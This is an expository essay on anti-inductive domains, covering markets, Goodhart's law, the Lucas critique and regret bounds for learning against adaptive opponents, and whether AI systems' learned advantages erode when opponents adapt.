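# Anti-inductive domains and the limits of learning from past data against opponents who adapt

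## What an anti-inductive domain is, and the argument built on it

Induction is reasoning from cases already seen to cases not yet seen. A farmer who sows by past frost dates relies on it, and so does a machine-learning system, which extracts patterns from records and applies them to new cases. Induction works as long as the process that produced the records stays the same. In some domains, called anti-inductive, the process changes because other people find the same pattern and weaken it by acting on it. The standard example is the stock market. If a share has risen every January, traders buy it in December, and the January rise shrinks or disappears.

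AI systems acquire much of their skill from past data. According to one argument, any advantage this gives them in markets, computer security and other competitive fields can only be temporary, because opponents will adapt until what the systems have learned no longer works.

### The coin and the bet

The term "anti-inductive" seems to go back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009), he asked readers to imagine that a coin with an unknown bias comes up heads nine times in a row, and to give the probability of heads on the tenth toss.

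The textbook answer uses Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that every toss has the same unknown chance f of heads, independently of the other tosses, and that all values of f between 0 and 1 are equally likely before the first toss (Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt, *Laplace's Rule of Succession*). After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is then (k + 1)/(n + 2). For nine heads in nine tosses, this is 10/11, or about 91%.

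A coin with bias f produces nine heads in a row with probability f⁹, so after such a run each value of f is weighted in proportion to f⁹, which favours high values. The chance of a tenth head is the average of f under these weights, which is the integral of f¹⁰ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of f⁹ over the same range. The integrals are 1/11 and 1/10, so the chance is 10/11.

Philosophers have long argued about the rule, which was the classical attempt to turn simple induction into a probability calculation, as Zabell recounts in *The Rule of Succession* (1989). Venn and Keynes were among those who ridiculed it. The philosopher of science John Norton objects that nobody may assume probabilities by default, because background facts have to warrant them. The facts about a coin warrant them fairly well, since its bias stays constant and does not depend on who has been watching.

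A betting market lacks that last feature. Yudkowsky wrote that a person who answers "ten-elevenths" is a fine scientist but will lose money in finance. The right answer there, he wrote, is that the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty if everyone else saw the same tosses.

Taken literally, this is wrong because, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, bettors' beliefs do not change the coin. They change the price of a bet on it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the next toss is heads. At a price of 50 cents, a buyer who has seen the nine heads expects a profit of about 41 cents. Every other bettor has seen them too, so they all want to buy, and the price climbs to about 91 cents. At that price, the buyer gains 9 cents ten times in eleven and loses 91 cents once in eleven, for an average profit of about zero. Heads is still as likely as Laplace's rule implies, but bettors can no longer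 profit from knowing it.

Yudkowsky added a postscript that accepts much of this. He explained that the coin is a "humorous exaggeration" of a world in which physical objects behave like market prices, and that "heads" stands for a traded asset that earns more than the market return. His actual claim is about prices: "An exploitable pricing regularity that is easily inducted degrades into inexploitable noise." He also called the market anti-inductive "rather than anti-regular". A market can have many regularities, and only those that enough participants have inferred fade.

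He presented the idea as the ordinary theory of efficient markets under a name that carries a stronger warning. Norton describes the theory similarly in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*. Traders compete so fiercely to act on any usable sign of a price move that the price already reflects the move by the time an ordinary investor sees the sign. Norton quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1965 that if people could be sure a price would rise, it would already have risen.

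Yudkowsky's own examples illustrate the argument more than they support it. He reports that the Dow Jones index once tended to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays, and that the effect disappeared after people noticed and published it, but he gives no figures. In his mortgage example, investors change the defaults themselves as well as the price. They believe that defaults are uncorrelated, so that a large pool of mortgages is safer than any single one, and they rush to buy. Interest rates on mortgages then fall, more borrowers default, and the defaults become more correlated. One commenter disputed this account of the financial crisis, arguing that the defaults had been correlated all along and the models were simply bad. If the commenter is right, investors were wrong about the pattern from the start and did not erode it.

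### A wider use of the word

In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the term "anti-inductive" outside finance. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), a series of audio readings of his essays, includes his summary that a thing is anti-inductive "if it fights back against your attempts to understand it." His example is a stock market that is always low on Tuesdays. When someone learns of the dip and buys on Tuesdays, the added demand raises the Tuesday price and eliminates the dip.

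This definition doesn't mention prices or profits, so it can cover any setting in which people respond to being understood. For example, Alexander called the norms of conversation anti-inductive in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Conversation Deliberately Skirts The Border Of Incomprehensibility*. Once people understand a way of talking too well, speakers have to replace it with something slightly harder to follow. The pattern erodes because people abandon one convention for another, not because a price adjusts.

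The wider definition is less precise. In the stock example, buying removes the Tuesday dip, and the amount of buying determines how much of the dip goes. A trader who notices the dip but doesn't buy has no effect on the price, so Alexander is imprecise when he sums up the example by saying that to detect a pattern is to destroy it.

Others have tried to define the term more precisely. The podcaster Will Jarvis recorded a discussion among several bloggers, *Anti-Inductivity with Suspended Reason, Quinn Lewandowski and Crispy Chicken*. Two of them and a colleague had used the term for six months before noticing that they meant different things by it. Crispy Chicken called a game anti-inductive if a helpful move leaks information that improves other players' strategies. Suspended Reason applied the term to two kinds of case: a visible prize that the first comer takes, such as a $20 bill on the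 floor of Grand Central station, and a winning strategy that other players see and then either copy or learn to counter. He said the colleague, who was absent, considered a game anti-inductive if it has no complete winning move, which would exclude tic-tac-toe. The essay *What if human reasoning is anti-inductive?* uses the word in an unrelated sense, for a way of updating beliefs in which having seen something makes seeing it again less likely, whether or not there is an opponent.

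### The working definition and its three conditions

A domain is anti-inductive when a regularity in it weakens because agents have learned it and act on it. A regularity that fades for some other reason does not count. The weakening can be partial, leaving the regularity with some of its value. Because the definition concerns particular regularities, one market can contain some that erode and others that last for decades.

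Erosion of this kind needs three conditions:

- other agents can observe the regularity, or can observe someone using it;
- they gain by responding to it;
- they are able to respond.

Patterns in public price records are easy to observe. A private discovery can also leak when someone uses it. The economics site VoxEU describes a trader who finds an underpriced asset in a market without noise, meaning trades made for erratic reasons unrelated to the asset's value. The trader cannot profit, because everyone else infers good news from the attempt to buy and refuses to sell at the old price. In a noisy market, the same order might be unrelated to the asset's value, so the trader can act on the discovery.

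How heavily a trader should use a discovery then depends on how fast it leaks. The finance newsletter Capital Gains gives the example of a signal that can earn $1 million a year if used heavily, with a 50% yearly chance that someone copies it, or $500,000 a year if used lightly, with a 20% chance. If copying comes at the end of a year and ends the profits, heavy use earns an average of $2 million over the life of the signal and light use earns $2.5 million, so the trader does better by holding back.

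Many market regularities persist even though they are public, because nobody gains by acting against them. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of two shares of Google stock, whose prices move together almost perfectly. Everyone knows this, but no one has a reason to push the prices apart. The commenter expected the rough frequency of market crashes to persist for the same reason, even if it became widely known. People can also gain from knowing a regularity without copying the behavior behind it. A goalkeeper who learns where a striker usually places penalties can dive that way, so the striker scores less often by keeping the habit.

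A mispricing can also persist because traders who see it and want to exploit it are unable to. Swedroe's *Mispricing Isn't Going Anywhere* lists the obstacles, which economists call limits to arbitrage. A trader who bets that an overpriced share will fall may eventually be right, but if the price rises first, the trader has to put up more capital or close the position at a loss. Transaction costs, taxes and limits on borrowing have a similar effect.

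### Three terms the argument relies on

Alpha is the return an investment earns above what the market pays for the same risk. If a fund earns 12% in a year and the market pays 9% for the same risk, its alpha is three percentage points. Alpha is the usual measure of a trading pattern's value, and traders call its decline over time alpha decay.

Unlike an environment that does not react to you, an adaptive opponent observes your behaviour and changes its own in response, to your disadvantage. *Against a Universal Trading Strategy* (2026) makes this distinction in finance, separating price paths generated independently of the trader from an adversarial environment constructed to defeat a particular trading algorithm. Bacteria are a borderline case. One of the 2009 commenters counted antibiotic resistance as anti-inductive, since a drug becomes less useful the more doctors exploit the weakness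 it targets. But bacteria do not observe doctors and learn from them, as traders learn from each other in a market. Resistance spreads through selection, because resistant strains leave more descendants.

A frozen model is a trained system whose weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while it is in use. Language models are commonly deployed this way, though they can still take in new information through the text users give them.

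### The argument

With these terms the argument takes three premises and a conclusion:

- First premise: in some domains, exploiting a profitable regularity weakens it.
- Second premise: skill learned from records of the past consists of such regularities.
- Third premise: an AI system cannot replace eroded regularities as fast as opponents erode them.
- Conclusion: an AI system's advantage in these domains is temporary.

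The first premise is a claim about the world that would hold even without computer trading. It applies only to some domains, and the three conditions indicate which ones. They also suggest that a pattern should erode faster where it is easy to see and cheap to exploit, and more slowly where using it takes scarce capital or leaves few traces.

The argument's second premise is that an AI system's learned skill is a stock of regularities that held in its past data. Technical analysis, the practice of forecasting prices from the shapes of price charts, relies on the same kind of skill. Its best-known pattern is the "head and shoulders", three peaks with the tallest in the middle, which according to a manual that Norton quotes is the most reliable sign that a rise is about to reverse. Suppose a trader learns this pattern from thousands of old charts, in which it really did precede falls. The trader's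 skill is then a link between a shape and what followed it. If enough others learn the same link, they sell as soon as the third peak forms, or before, and the fall comes too early for anyone who waits for the full pattern. An AI system may find far subtler patterns in far more data, but according to the second premise its skill is still of this kind.

The argument needs a third premise, because the first two imply only that each learned pattern loses value with use, and a system could make up for that by finding new ones. The third premise is that the system finds new patterns more slowly than its opponents wear out the old ones. Suppose a trading system has twenty working patterns and opponents wear out five a year. Its position stays the same if it finds five replacements of equal value each year, but with only three it has two fewer patterns each year. The same commenter who brought up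 bacteria made this comparison when he wrote that the usefulness of induction depends on the relative speeds at which the competing agents learn. A frozen model is the clearest case, because its weights do not change during use, while its opponents can keep studying it.

The conclusion that an advantage will be temporary does not specify how long it will last. It could last a week or fifteen years, which would matter very differently to whoever holds it. The conclusion also does not cover every way to make money in a competitive field. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post listed several sources of excess return that do not depend on a secret pattern, including buying from people who need cash quickly and arranging trades that lower someone else's tax bill. This income is payment for a service, and an AI system could keep earning it after its rivals had worked out exactly what it was doing.

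## How erosion by opponents differs from noise, drift and self-fulfilling belief

When a model stops working, opponents are only one possible cause. The pattern may never have existed, the world may have changed for unrelated reasons, or people's belief in the pattern may have altered events. Any claim that opponents eroded the pattern needs evidence that distinguishes their effect from these three causes.

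### Four reasons a model stops working

Some apparent patterns are only noise. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 worthless trading rules on past prices and keeps those that pass a test which a worthless rule passes 5% of the time. About 50 rules will survive by luck, and they will do no better than chance as soon as someone uses them. Finance researchers call this data mining. An analyst can detect it by testing a rule out-of-sample, on data from the same period that nobody used to find the rule. If the rule fails there, its earlier success was probably luck, because neither the world nor any opponent had time to change.

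**The world changed by itself.** Drift is any change over time in the process that generates the data, which strictly includes changes that opponents cause. This paragraph covers only drift that would have happened even if nobody had found the pattern. For example, an energy company that predicts gas demand from the outdoor temperature will start to overestimate demand as households insulate their homes. Its errors will grow as insulation improves, and they would grow just as fast if the company had never used its forecasts.

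**Belief can strengthen a pattern.** A bank run is the classic example. A model based on a bank's accounts may correctly classify it as sound, but the bank fails if depositors hear a rumour that it will and withdraw their money. *An Engine, Not a Camera*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006), describes the same mechanism in the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. Banks feared that securities firms would go bankrupt and refused them credit, which itself threatened to bankrupt the firms. In such cases, failure follows the rumour more reliably as more people believe it, while equally sound banks that are not the subject of a rumour survive.

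If traders eliminated the weekday effect in the Dow that Yudkowsky described, the effect should have begun to shrink once they could have learned of it. Trading records should show extra buying on the weak days and extra selling on the strong ones, and the effect should have lasted longer in markets where trading is expensive. Without such evidence, its disappearance could equally mean that it was a coincidence.

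### Holmes and Moriarty

Economists worried about forecasts that undermine themselves long before anyone used the word "anti-inductive". Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, took an example from Sherlock Holmes in his 1928 dissertation on economic forecasting. Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty on the train to Dover. If Moriarty will be waiting at Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can foresee this and wait there instead, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and so on.

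The blog post *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) quotes Morgenstern's conclusion that the chain of guesses "can never be broken by an act of knowledge", but only by an arbitrary decision. He thought the problem became worse with more than two people, as in a market, and inferred that unlimited foresight is incompatible with economic equilibrium.

Morgenstern's paradox is about reasoning rather than learning, so it falls outside the working definition. Holmes and Moriarty face each other once, with no record of earlier journeys, so there is no regularity to weaken. If Holmes had escaped a dozen times by getting off early, Moriarty could have learned the habit and waited at the earlier station, and the trick would have eroded in the sense used here. In the solution game theory later provided, both men choose at random.

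### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Economists measure the money supply in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited observations.

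His comparison between targeted and untargeted measures is a sensible way to separate the effect of control from ordinary drift. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 disturbed the whole economy, as he acknowledges, so they do not easily explain why the targeted measures deteriorated most. Chance might explain part of the difference, because the measure with the best past record has usually had some luck and should deteriorate more than the others even if no central bank targets it.

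Goodhart's law is also broader than the working definition, because a regularity can collapse under pressure without anyone having learned it. Suppose a government notices that births rise after years in which jewellers sell many wedding rings, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples marry and have children anyway. The policy fails because the government mistook a correlation for a cause, not because anyone outmanoeuvred it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which heavy reliance on a metric can backfire. The money targets would be a case of erosion if, for example, banks had learned which deposits the central bank counted and moved their customers' money into accounts it didn't count.

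### The Lucas critique

Goodhart wrote that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, which has a full theoretical argument behind it. When Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), set out the critique, economists were comparing policies with models of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside influences, ε is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists changed x and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ reflects how people make decisions, and that those decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy rule therefore changes θ too.

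One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the relationship in past data between high inflation and low unemployment. In Lucas's simplified version, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general inflation for higher demand for its own product. The relationship is then

output above trend = a × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

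Suppose a is 0.5 and firms expect inflation of 2%. A year of 4% inflation then raises output 1% above trend. While expectations stay at 2%, the data show a steady trade-off, and a government might conclude that permanent inflation of 4% would keep output above trend. But firms would come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation would fall to zero, and output would return to trend.

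This comes close to the working definition, since people learn something and act on it, and a relationship the government was exploiting disappears. But the firms learn the new inflation rate, and they do not have to know that the Phillips curve exists or be the government's rivals.

A larger difference is that Lucas claimed relationships change with policy, not that they weaken. In his example, a tax credit for firms that invest, firms' expectations make the policy more powerful. Earlier estimates of its effect had assumed that firms would expect the credit to be permanent. If they expect it to end soon, they have a reason to invest while it lasts. For a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large, although he thought a more realistic model would lower the ratio somewhat.

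Announcing a rule also has opposite effects in policy and in trading. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond should follow rules that citizens know and understand. But a trader who announced a profitable rule would attract imitators, who would erode the profit.

Lucas did not think his critique ruled out short-term forecasting. A forecaster who gives recent data more weight can follow slow changes in θ, whether they come from people adapting or from new technology, which Lucas mentions in a footnote as a separate source of drift. The forecaster's model may then predict the next few quarters well and still be useless for judging a new policy. For the argument about AI, this means that a good forecasting record does not show what will happen once someone acts on the forecasts on a large scale.

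### Trends that feed on themselves

Momentum trading, or buying what has recently risen, is harder to classify. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that markets also have an "inductive" side, because traders who notice a rising price buy and push it up further, until the trend "breaks under its own weight". Another commenter mentioned "reflexivity", the investor George Soros's theory that markets prolong trends and carry prices past their fair value.

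While the trend grows, it is a case of self-fulfilling belief. Whether its end counts as erosion depends on why the buying stops. A third commenter pointed out that everyone who believes in the trend will eventually have bought. If the price stops rising only because no buyers remain, no opponent needs to have learned anything. But traders may also see the end coming and sell early. In a comment on the Dutch tulip mania, the blogger Gwern described how each speculator wants to get out just before the crash and helps to cause it by leaving. This is erosion because the sellers act on what they have learned about the trend.

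A single trend is also different from the rule "buy what has recently risen". Every trend ends, but the rule can keep making money if new trends keep forming. It erodes only if traders who know it buy or sell so early that they leave less profit for the next user. The commenters offered no data on whether this happens.

### The option-pricing formula

A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a set price on or before a given date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such a contract should cost, and the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago that year. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, argues that their theory changed the market, generally "in a way that made itself more true".

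MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, give two reasons for the formula's success. Markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, and traders used it for arbitrage, or profiting from price gaps. Suppose the formula values an option at $5 and the market price is $6. A trader can sell the option, hedge by trading the underlying share, and expect to gain about $1. As more traders do the same, the price might fall to $5.10, which leaves a gain of 10 cents.

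The trades in this example make the formula a better description of prices, which is self-fulfilling, and shrink the profit from deviations, which is anti-inductive. Because the same trades have both effects, it is misleading to ask whether option prices as a whole are anti-inductive. An AI system trained to predict option prices with the formula would have become more accurate as the formula's use spread, while a system trained to profit from errors in those prices would have earned less.

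The size of the Black-Scholes formula's influence is in dispute. Mixon (2009) found that the boom in option trading did not bring an equally sharp change in every aspect of pricing. He argues that the formula refined methods traders already used, and that the new exchange directly caused the boom. Belief alone is also not enough to make any formula accurate. The review *MacKenzie's Engine* (2006) notes that MacKenzie considers it a "crude claim" that authoritative people could have made an arbitrary formula come true. The blog essay *Performativity in Science. The Rise and Fall of the Black-Scholes Model* (2023) likewise stresses that a theory can shape its subject only under the right conditions. If a formula were badly wrong, other traders would have an incentive to bet against its users.

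The formula's good fit did not last either. According to Nicolas Brisset, MacKenzie and Millo's account of its empirical success covers the years from 1973 to 1987, the year of the crash. The formula assumes that share prices follow a random walk in which very large daily moves are extremely rare. If prices vary by 20% a year, a typical daily move is about 1.3%, and the crash's one-day fall of 22.6% was nearly 20 times as large. The crash was strong evidence against this assumption. Counting the loss of fit as erosion would require showing that traders had learned the formula and that their use of it helped drive prices away from it.

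### Mortgage defaults

In Yudkowsky's mortgage example, investors' belief that defaults are independent makes the defaults more correlated. The commenter who blamed bad models also disputed the logic, saying that independence "doesn't stop being real just because people believe in it." He argued that pricing the pools correctly could have made mortgages permanently cheaper. Another commenter replied with a possible mechanism, though he did not claim it had happened. Companies and people who lose money on mortgage securities have mortgages themselves and employ others who do, so one bad bet can set off a chain of defaults.

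The disagreement is hard to settle from default records alone, because correlated defaults can look independent for years. In a pool of 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default in a given year, the chance of more than 15 defaults in one year is less than 1 in 20,000 if defaults are independent. If the chance of default is instead 2% in nine years out of ten and 32% in the tenth, when house prices slump, the average is still 5%, but the chance of more than 15 defaults in a year is about 1 in 10. An analyst with data only from ordinary years would see defaults that look independent and wrongly conclude that they are.

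Earlier slumps could help separate the two explanations, though both could be true. If defaults had clustered in slumps before the investment boom, the models were wrong from the start. If clustering became much stronger after the boom, mainly in places where investors' money had loosened lending, investors' belief probably helped cause it.

If investors did make defaults more correlated, the case meets the working definition, because they learned a regularity and weakened it by acting on it in large numbers. Many people using the same pattern can therefore erode it even if no opponent plans a countermove.

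### Predictable events and unpredictable prices

The coin with nine heads stayed predictable after bets on it stopped paying. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the general point that "future EVENTS can be predictable, but future PRICES cannot."

Take a contract that pays $1 if a later toss of the same coin, say the twentieth, comes up heads. By Laplace's rule its price is now 10/11, or 90.9 cents. If the tenth toss is heads, the price rises to 11/12, or 91.7 cents. If it is tails, the price drops to 10/12, or 83.3 cents. The expected price after the tenth toss is

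(10/11 × 11/12) + (1/11 × 10/12) = 10/11,

which is exactly today's price. The price will probably rise, but a fall would be ten times as large as a rise, and falls are one-tenth as likely. A trader who correctly predicts "heads" and "up" still makes no money on average.

Suppose analysts can forecast a phone maker's sales for next year to within a few per cent. The forecast will stay accurate after they publish it, because customers have no reason to make it wrong. The share price already reflects the expected sales, so it moves when sales turn out higher or lower than expected. A system that forecasts sales only as well as the market does can't profit from trading on its forecasts. To beat the market, it would need information about sales that the price doesn't yet reflect. The phone maker can still use the system's forecasts to decide how many parts to order.

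Few domains are therefore entirely anti-inductive. Whether an AI system's skill will erode depends on which quantities it has learned to predict and whether other people gain by acting on the same predictions.

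## What can be proved about learning against an opponent who adapts

The worst opponent a forecaster can face knows the forecasting method completely and works out the forecast before choosing the outcome. Mathematicians have studied this case and milder versions since the 1950s. Their theorems let us calculate how much such an opponent can harm a learner's performance and how well the learner can still do.

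### The diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that there can be no "universal learning machine", meaning a computer program that eventually detects any pattern a program can generate. Sterkenburg recounts the proof in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), and Legg gives a short version for sequences of zeros and ones in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). For any deterministic program that reads the bits so far and forecasts the next one, an opponent with a copy can run the program, read each forecast and write down the other bit, so that every forecast is wrong.

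Suppose the program forecasts whichever bit has been more common so far, and forecasts 0 when there is a tie. The first four rounds go like this:

| Bits so far | Forecast | Bit the opponent writes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bits alternate, so a program that always forecasts the opposite of the last bit would get every one right after the first. But the opponent can make that program wrong every time too. If it starts by forecasting 0, the opponent writes 1, so it forecasts 0 again, and the opponent keeps writing 1. The majority program would predict this sequence, 1111…, perfectly after the first bit.

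A more sophisticated program has the same weakness. The opponent can defeat it by running a copy and flipping its output, which takes only a short extra instruction. Legg measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, so the sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor. He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself. This holds even for predictors with unlimited data and computing time.

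Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction seems to escape the argument because it learns every computable pattern, but no program can carry it out exactly. Sterkenburg argues that even if we accept this limitation, the theory does not give us a universal learning machine.

To use the diagonal construction, a real opponent needs enough access to compute the forecast in advance and enough control to choose the outcome. Opponents have this access if a developer publishes the weights of a frozen, deterministic model. Control is rarer. The weather does not respond to forecasts, and a single trader can move a price only by a limited amount.

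A predictor can limit how often it is wrong by forecasting at random. If it flips a fair coin for each forecast, and the opponent must choose the bit before seeing the flip, the forecast is right half the time whatever the opponent does. Over 1,000 bits, that is about 500 correct forecasts instead of none. A biased coin does worse, because if the predictor forecasts 1 with a probability of 70%, the opponent writes 0 and the forecast is right only 30% of the time. Legg points out that an opponent who can simulate a randomised predictor can always hold it to about 50%, so no method can guarantee more.

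### Multiplicative weights

A learner who only flips coins gives up every pattern that the opponent fails to hide. The multiplicative-weights algorithm keeps most of the protection and still profits from a pattern if one lasts. It chooses among N given strategies over T rounds. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), it works as follows:

1. Give each strategy a weight of 1.
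2. In each round, pick a strategy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follow it.
3. After the round, find out what each strategy would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each strategy's weight by e^(−η × its loss), and start the next round.

The number η sets the speed of learning, and the value that gives the best guarantee is √(8 ln N / T). With N = 10 strategies and T = 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136. A strategy that loses 1 in a round then keeps 87% of its weight. If one strategy's total loss is 20 higher than another's, the learner is about 15 times less likely to pick it in the next round.

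Regret is the gap between the learner's total loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For this algorithm

expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With N = 10 and T = 1,000, the bound is about 34, or 0.034 a round. It grows slowly with the number of strategies, rising to about 59 with 1,000 strategies. The guarantee holds even if an opponent sets the losses after studying the learner's past moves and current probabilities, as long as the opponent cannot foresee the random pick.

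The proof uses the sum of the weights. Write L for the learner's total expected loss and L* for the total loss of the best strategy. At the end, the sum is at least as large as the best strategy's weight, which is e^(−ηL*). The sum starts at N, and in each round it shrinks by a factor that depends on the learner's expected loss, so that it ends no higher than N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Putting the two facts together and taking logarithms gives

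L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A larger η reduces the first term, because the learner finds the best strategy sooner, but it increases the second, because the learner overreacts to chance. The two terms are equal at the best η, about 17 each in the example.

The learner's actual loss also depends on luck in the random picks. Allowing for this, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound shows that regret in the example is at most about 73 with a probability of at least 95%. They also prove that no other algorithm can do much better in general. When N and T are large, for any learner, some sequence of losses pushes regret close to √(T ln N / 2).

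Randomness is essential here too. Suppose the two available strategies are "always forecast 0" and "always forecast 1". A diagonal opponent makes a deterministic learner wrong in all 1,000 rounds. One of the two strategies is wrong at most 500 times, so the learner's regret is at least 500. Multiplicative weights, which randomizes its forecasts, has an expected regret of at most 19.

### Why low regret may not mean profit

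Suppose each round of trading pays between −$1 and +$1, and the algorithm's loss scale runs from 0 for winning a dollar to 1 for losing a dollar. Each unit of regret is then worth $2, so a regret of 34 is worth $68. If the best of the ten strategies makes $200 over the 1,000 rounds, the learner can expect to make at least $132. But if opponents have adapted to all ten and the best only breaks even, the guarantee still allows an expected loss of $68.

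The best fixed strategy can also be a poor benchmark in an anti-inductive domain. If it earns $100 in the first 500 rounds and loses $100 in the next 500, a learner can match it and earn nothing. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show how to compete with a more demanding benchmark, the best sequence of strategies with a limited number of switches. The learner treats each possible sequence as a single strategy. With ten strategies, 1,000 rounds and at most one switch, there are 89,920 sequences, and the bound on expected regret rises from 34 for fixed strategies to about 76. With up to ten switches, the bound is about 198, or 0.2 a round.

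These figures bear on the third premise, about whether a system can keep pace with erosion. A learner can follow a changing set of good strategies without foreseeing the changes, but the guarantee weakens as the changes become more frequent. It also covers only the strategies on the original list. If opponents erode all of them, the learner needs new ones, which the algorithm has no way to find.

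### Opponents who react to past moves

Regret has a more basic flaw as a measure of success against an adaptive opponent. It compares the learner's loss with what a fixed strategy would have lost against the same moves, even though the opponent might have responded differently to that strategy.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi illustrate the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player loses 1/3 if both players cooperate and 2/3 if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates loses nothing, and the one who cooperated loses 1. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the player's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, two simple players would get these results:

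| Player | Total loss | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 333 | 333 | 0 |
| Always defects | 666 | 0 | 333 |

The player who always cooperates has an ordinary regret of 333 because defecting against the opponent's actual moves, which were all cooperative, would have produced no loss. But if the player had defected, the opponent would have retaliated from the second round on. A learner that minimises ordinary regret ends up defecting almost all the time and loses twice as much as it needs to. A fund makes a similar mistake if it tests a much larger version of its strategy on recorded prices, because the larger orders would have changed those prices.

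The last column uses policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed for such cases in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). Policy regret is the learner's loss minus what it would have lost by playing the best single action from the start, with the opponent reacting to that action.

Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. In their proof, the opponent selects an action that the learner might play first. If the learner starts with that action, every action brings a loss of 1 in every later round; otherwise, all losses are zero. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner with a 50% chance of starting with the selected action loses about 500 on average, while a player who always used some other action would lose nothing. Ordinary regret is still zero, because all actions bring the same loss within any round. Better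 learning cannot help, because the learner has no information about which action was selected before making its first move.

Better guarantees are possible if the opponent responds only to the learner's last m moves. The learner can then repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds and treat the block's average loss as a single result. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent is responding only to the current action, so the rest of the block shows the loss from sticking with that action. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret over T rounds then grows in proportion to T^(2/3), while ordinary regret can be kept to growth in proportion to √T. Ignoring constants, policy regret over a million rounds is 10,000, or only 0.01 a round, compared with 1,000 for ordinary regret. Tit for tat responds only to the last move, but a rival firm that keeps records for years may respond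 to moves so far back that the blocks would have to be impractically long.

Low policy regret is not always a better goal than low ordinary regret. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give an example with two actions that both have a loss of 1 in every round of the first half of the game. In the second half, the opponent assigns a loss of 0 to the action the learner has used less often and a loss of 1 to the other. A player who repeats one action therefore incurs a loss in every round, while a learner with low ordinary regret switches to the action with no loss and incurs losses in only about half of the rounds.

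An opponent can also exploit a learner that relies on past averages, such as multiplicative weights, whose weights depend only on total past losses. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) describes a game in which the opponent plays one move for the first half and another for the second. After the switch, the learner's totals still reflect the first half, so it does not adopt the reply that would hurt the opponent. The opponent gains an average of about 1 per round over the whole game. If the opponent had instead announced its best fixed strategy in advance and the learner had played its best reply, the opponent would have gained nothing.

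*Mean-based algorithms* (2026) disputes that this makes the learner exploitable. The learner's regret stays low in the same game, so the paper calls such algorithms "predictable" instead. Both descriptions can be right, because the game is not zero-sum and the opponent's gain need not come from the learner. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains that a learner can remove the opponent's extra gain by using a stricter algorithm that keeps "swap regret" low, meaning that no rule such as "play B wherever you played A" would have helped much in hindsight. In an ordinary repeated game, the opponent then gains no more than it could by announcing a fixed strategy.

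### Matching pennies and equilibrium strategies

Some games have a strategy that is safe without any learning. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in secret. The matcher wins $1 from the other player if the choices are the same and pays $1 if they differ. Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q. The matcher's average gain per round is then

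(2p − 1)(2q − 1) dollars.

If p is 0.5, the first bracket is zero, so the average gain is zero whatever q is. This is the matcher's equilibrium strategy. The average gain stays zero even if the matcher announces the strategy and an opponent studies a million rounds of it. The opponent would have to predict the individual coin flips to gain anything.

This protection means giving up winnings against a weak opponent. Against someone who plays heads 70% of the time, a matcher who always plays heads gains an average of 40 cents a round, or $400 over 1,000 rounds, while the equilibrium strategy gains nothing. But the matcher who always plays heads would lose $1 a round if the opponent noticed and switched to tails. A compromise is to play heads 60% of the time, which gains 8 cents a round while the opponent's habit lasts and risks losing 20 cents a round if the opponent adapts. That gain depends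 on a learned regularity and can erode, but an opponent who adapts can't push the equilibrium strategy's average result below zero.

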